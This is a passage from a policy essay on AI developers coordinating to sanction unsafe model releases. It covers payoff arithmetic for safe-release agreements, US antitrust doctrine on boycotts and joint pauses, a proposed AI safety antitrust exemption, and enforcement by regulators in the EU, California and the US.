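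Matching also depends on how many developers take part. Suppose some of the six developers agree to release safely as long as every other member of the agreement does. Each gives up 6 and is spared a loss of 4 from every other member. With two members, each is spared only 4, so both would do better to release unsafely. With three, each is spared 8 and gains 2 overall, even if the other three developers stay unsafe. In this example, a promise between Anthropic and OpenAI would therefore need a third developer to be worth keeping, although having evaluators on site is probably a much smaller sacrifice than holding back a release.

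### When a joint refusal is illegal

The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as price-fixing, as illegal *per se*, without examining their effects. They judge most others under the *rule of reason*, weighing the benefits for competition against the harm.

Courts may condemn a *group boycott*, in which competitors agree not to deal with a company, automatically or only after weighing its effects on competition. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), the Supreme Court indicated that automatic condemnation was most appropriate when the group had market power or controlled something its competitors needed. Frontier developers that jointly denied a competitor computing power or access to their models might meet that test. They could more easily defend a refusal to share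 test data that the competitor could produce for itself.

A good motive offers little protection under antitrust law. In *Fashion Originators' Guild* (1941), dress manufacturers refused to supply shops that sold copies of their designs. Their guild inspected the shops, held hearings and fined members that broke its rules, much like the pooled enforcement in the models. The Supreme Court held that the boycott was illegal, and would have been even if the copying had been unlawful.

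The Court has been similarly suspicious of safety arguments. In *Radiant Burners* (1961), a manufacturer alleged that gas companies refused to supply gas for its burner because a trade association that included its competitors had not approved the burner. The Court allowed the claim to proceed. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), it rejected engineers' argument that competitive bidding would lead to unsafe buildings. Developers that jointly cut off a competitor would therefore have to show that their action benefited competition, not only that it made the public safer.

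Agreements to slow down together raise a related problem, because courts may see them as restrictions on output. Felstead examines a 2023 proposal by Alaga and Schuett under which all developers would pause certain work when one developer's model turned out to have dangerous capabilities. The legal risk depends on how they arrange it:

- If each developer decides for itself whether to pause, there is little risk, because there is no agreement.
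- If they sign a contract to pause, a court could well find it illegal per se.
- If each makes a separate agreement with the same auditor, the effect on output may be similar, but objective tests would give them a better case under the rule of reason.
- If a law requires the pause, complying with it doesn't violate antitrust law.

Under this scheme, when one developer's model fails, the safe developers stop work too. This might protect the public, but it would be a poor punishment because the offender would not fall behind its competitors.

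Companies risk a lawsuit even without a signed agreement. On September 18, 2026, six days after Amodei's essay, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* reports their claim that the companies agreed to slow development, which would make paid subscriptions less valuable. The plaintiffs rely heavily on public statements of support that the other companies' leaders made the day the essay appeared. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*, they trace the coordination to a joint statement in July about competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

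### What a developer may do alone

A company without monopoly power is generally free to choose its customers. Under *United States v. Colgate* (1919), it can also announce in advance when it will refuse to sell. A developer could therefore write safety conditions into its contracts and cut off a competitor that broke them. A dominant supplier has to be more careful, especially if it ends a profitable arrangement to weaken a competitor.

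Several developers may legally cut off the same offender if each decides independently. Courts have not treated parallel conduct as an agreement merely because each company takes account of the others. But developers can't safely ask one another who is willing to join in, which is what enforcers do in the model of coordinated punishment. Each has to act without knowing whether others will, and so risks facing all the retaliation alone.

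Reporting a competitor to a regulator carries less antitrust risk than jointly refusing to supply it, which could lead to a lawsuit. Under the *Noerr-Pennington* doctrine, which grew out of two Supreme Court cases in the 1960s, antitrust law generally doesn't apply to genuine attempts to persuade the government to act, even when competitors make them together. Six developers could therefore jointly ask a regulator to investigate a seventh, though the doctrine doesn't protect sham petitions meant only to harass someone.

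### Proposals for a safety exemption

In July 2026, senators and representatives from both parties introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). It would exempt companies from antitrust law when they exchange information and assistance about certain AI risks, or when they agree to delay or limit the release or development of AI after notifying the Department of Justice.

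The bill covers risks such as help with weapons of mass destruction, damage to critical infrastructure, and systems that people can't monitor or shut down. It would not cover many other unsafe releases, including most that cause only fraud or embarrassment. Companies would also have to prove that they acted in good faith and for no substantial purpose other than reducing a covered risk.

The bill's provision on sharing information could make sanctions easier to impose. Two developers could compare evidence about a third developer's model, and each could then decide for itself whether to keep supplying that developer. The bill doesn't allow them to use the exchange to organize a boycott.

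It is less clear whether the provision on delays could cover a joint sanction. Developers might argue that denying an offender computing power counts as "otherwise limiting" the deployment of a dangerous system. The bill explicitly excludes boycotts only from the provision on information. But the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026), from the Office of Senator Adam Schiff, lists boycotts among the practices that would remain illegal. A developer that expected to win the offender's customers would also struggle to prove that safety was its only substantial purpose.

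Companies disagree about whether they need an exemption. Amodei asked for a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations, and Google supported the bill in a statement published by the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026). Altman replied to Amodei that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption or legislation, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, SpaceXAI face lawsuit over 'AI slowdown pact'* (2026). In October, Koenig's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (2026) reported that AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

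Antitrust officials are skeptical of an exemption for AI developers. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, used the phrase "moat-digging" and suspects that regulation combined with an exemption would protect the largest companies from competition. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, thinks existing law can accommodate safety cooperation and has offered to meet any developer with a specific concern. Jonathan Kanter, who previously headed the division, argued that legitimate safety work needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it.

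Most of the antitrust experts who responded anonymously to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) also opposed a formal exemption. The most common view was that agency guidance would help. One respondent warned that industries have long used safety as a pretext for standards that restrict competition.

Guidance would not solve the whole problem, because private plaintiffs and states can sue even when federal agencies approve. A company can ask the Justice Department to review a plan in advance, but Just Security points out that the review often takes months. By then, an unsafe model may already have done most of its damage.

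Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported in September that senators had secured a narrow version of the antitrust exemption in the annual defense bill. Congress was still negotiating the bill's final text at the end of November, so the exemption's fate remained uncertain.

### When regulators do the punishing

Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to enforce the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models. It can demand information, evaluate a model, require its developer to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company that builds products on another developer's model has a formal right to complain about it, and other competitors can send the Commission evidence.

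California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report critical safety incidents and lets members of the public report them too. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is small for the largest developers. In the EU, a company with annual revenue of $40 billion could be fined up to $1.2 billion. A New York law similar to California's takes effect in January 2027.

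A developer that reports a competitor gives up much less than one that cuts off a customer. Suppose reporting lowers the developer's payoff by 0.1, while an ordinary sanction lowers it by 1. If preventing one later release is worth 4 to the developer, it gains by reporting whenever it sees more than a 2.5% chance of preventing one, compared with 25% for an ordinary sanction. Second-order free-riding is still possible, but a developer gains only a tenth as much by leaving the reporting to others.

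The main weakness is that the regulator may not act. If it penalizes one unsafe release in five, the penalty has to exceed 30 to deter a developer that gains 6 from the release. Few competitors could inflict a loss that large, but a government can. The regulator also has to check each accusation, since a developer may gain customers by falsely reporting a competitor.

Governments can also make peer sanctions unnecessary. In June 2026, US export controls forced Anthropic to withdraw public access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, according to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026). The government also asked OpenAI to limit the rollout of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Anthropic withdrew access without any competitor having to sanction it.

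The episode also shows the risks of leaving enforcement to a government. Members of Congress from both parties questioned the legal basis for the controls, and a legal technology company sued. The government lifted the controls after 18 days but reserved the right to reconsider. Developers will find it hard to learn which releases are acceptable if a government acts case by case and doesn't explain its standard.

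Congress has considered more regular oversight. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft bill that would require the largest developers to undergo outside audits twice a year and report critical incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. In November, Trahan was revising a related bill to expand incident reporting and require audits when AI systems help build new models. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) reports that she might proceed without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Democrats, who won majorities in both chambers that month, also plan to examine how AI companies disclose safety incidents.

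Mandatory audits would spare developers much of the work of detecting unsafe conduct. If the results were public, a developer could cite them to justify cutting off a competitor unilaterally, without first paying for tests or persuading others that its accusation was honest.
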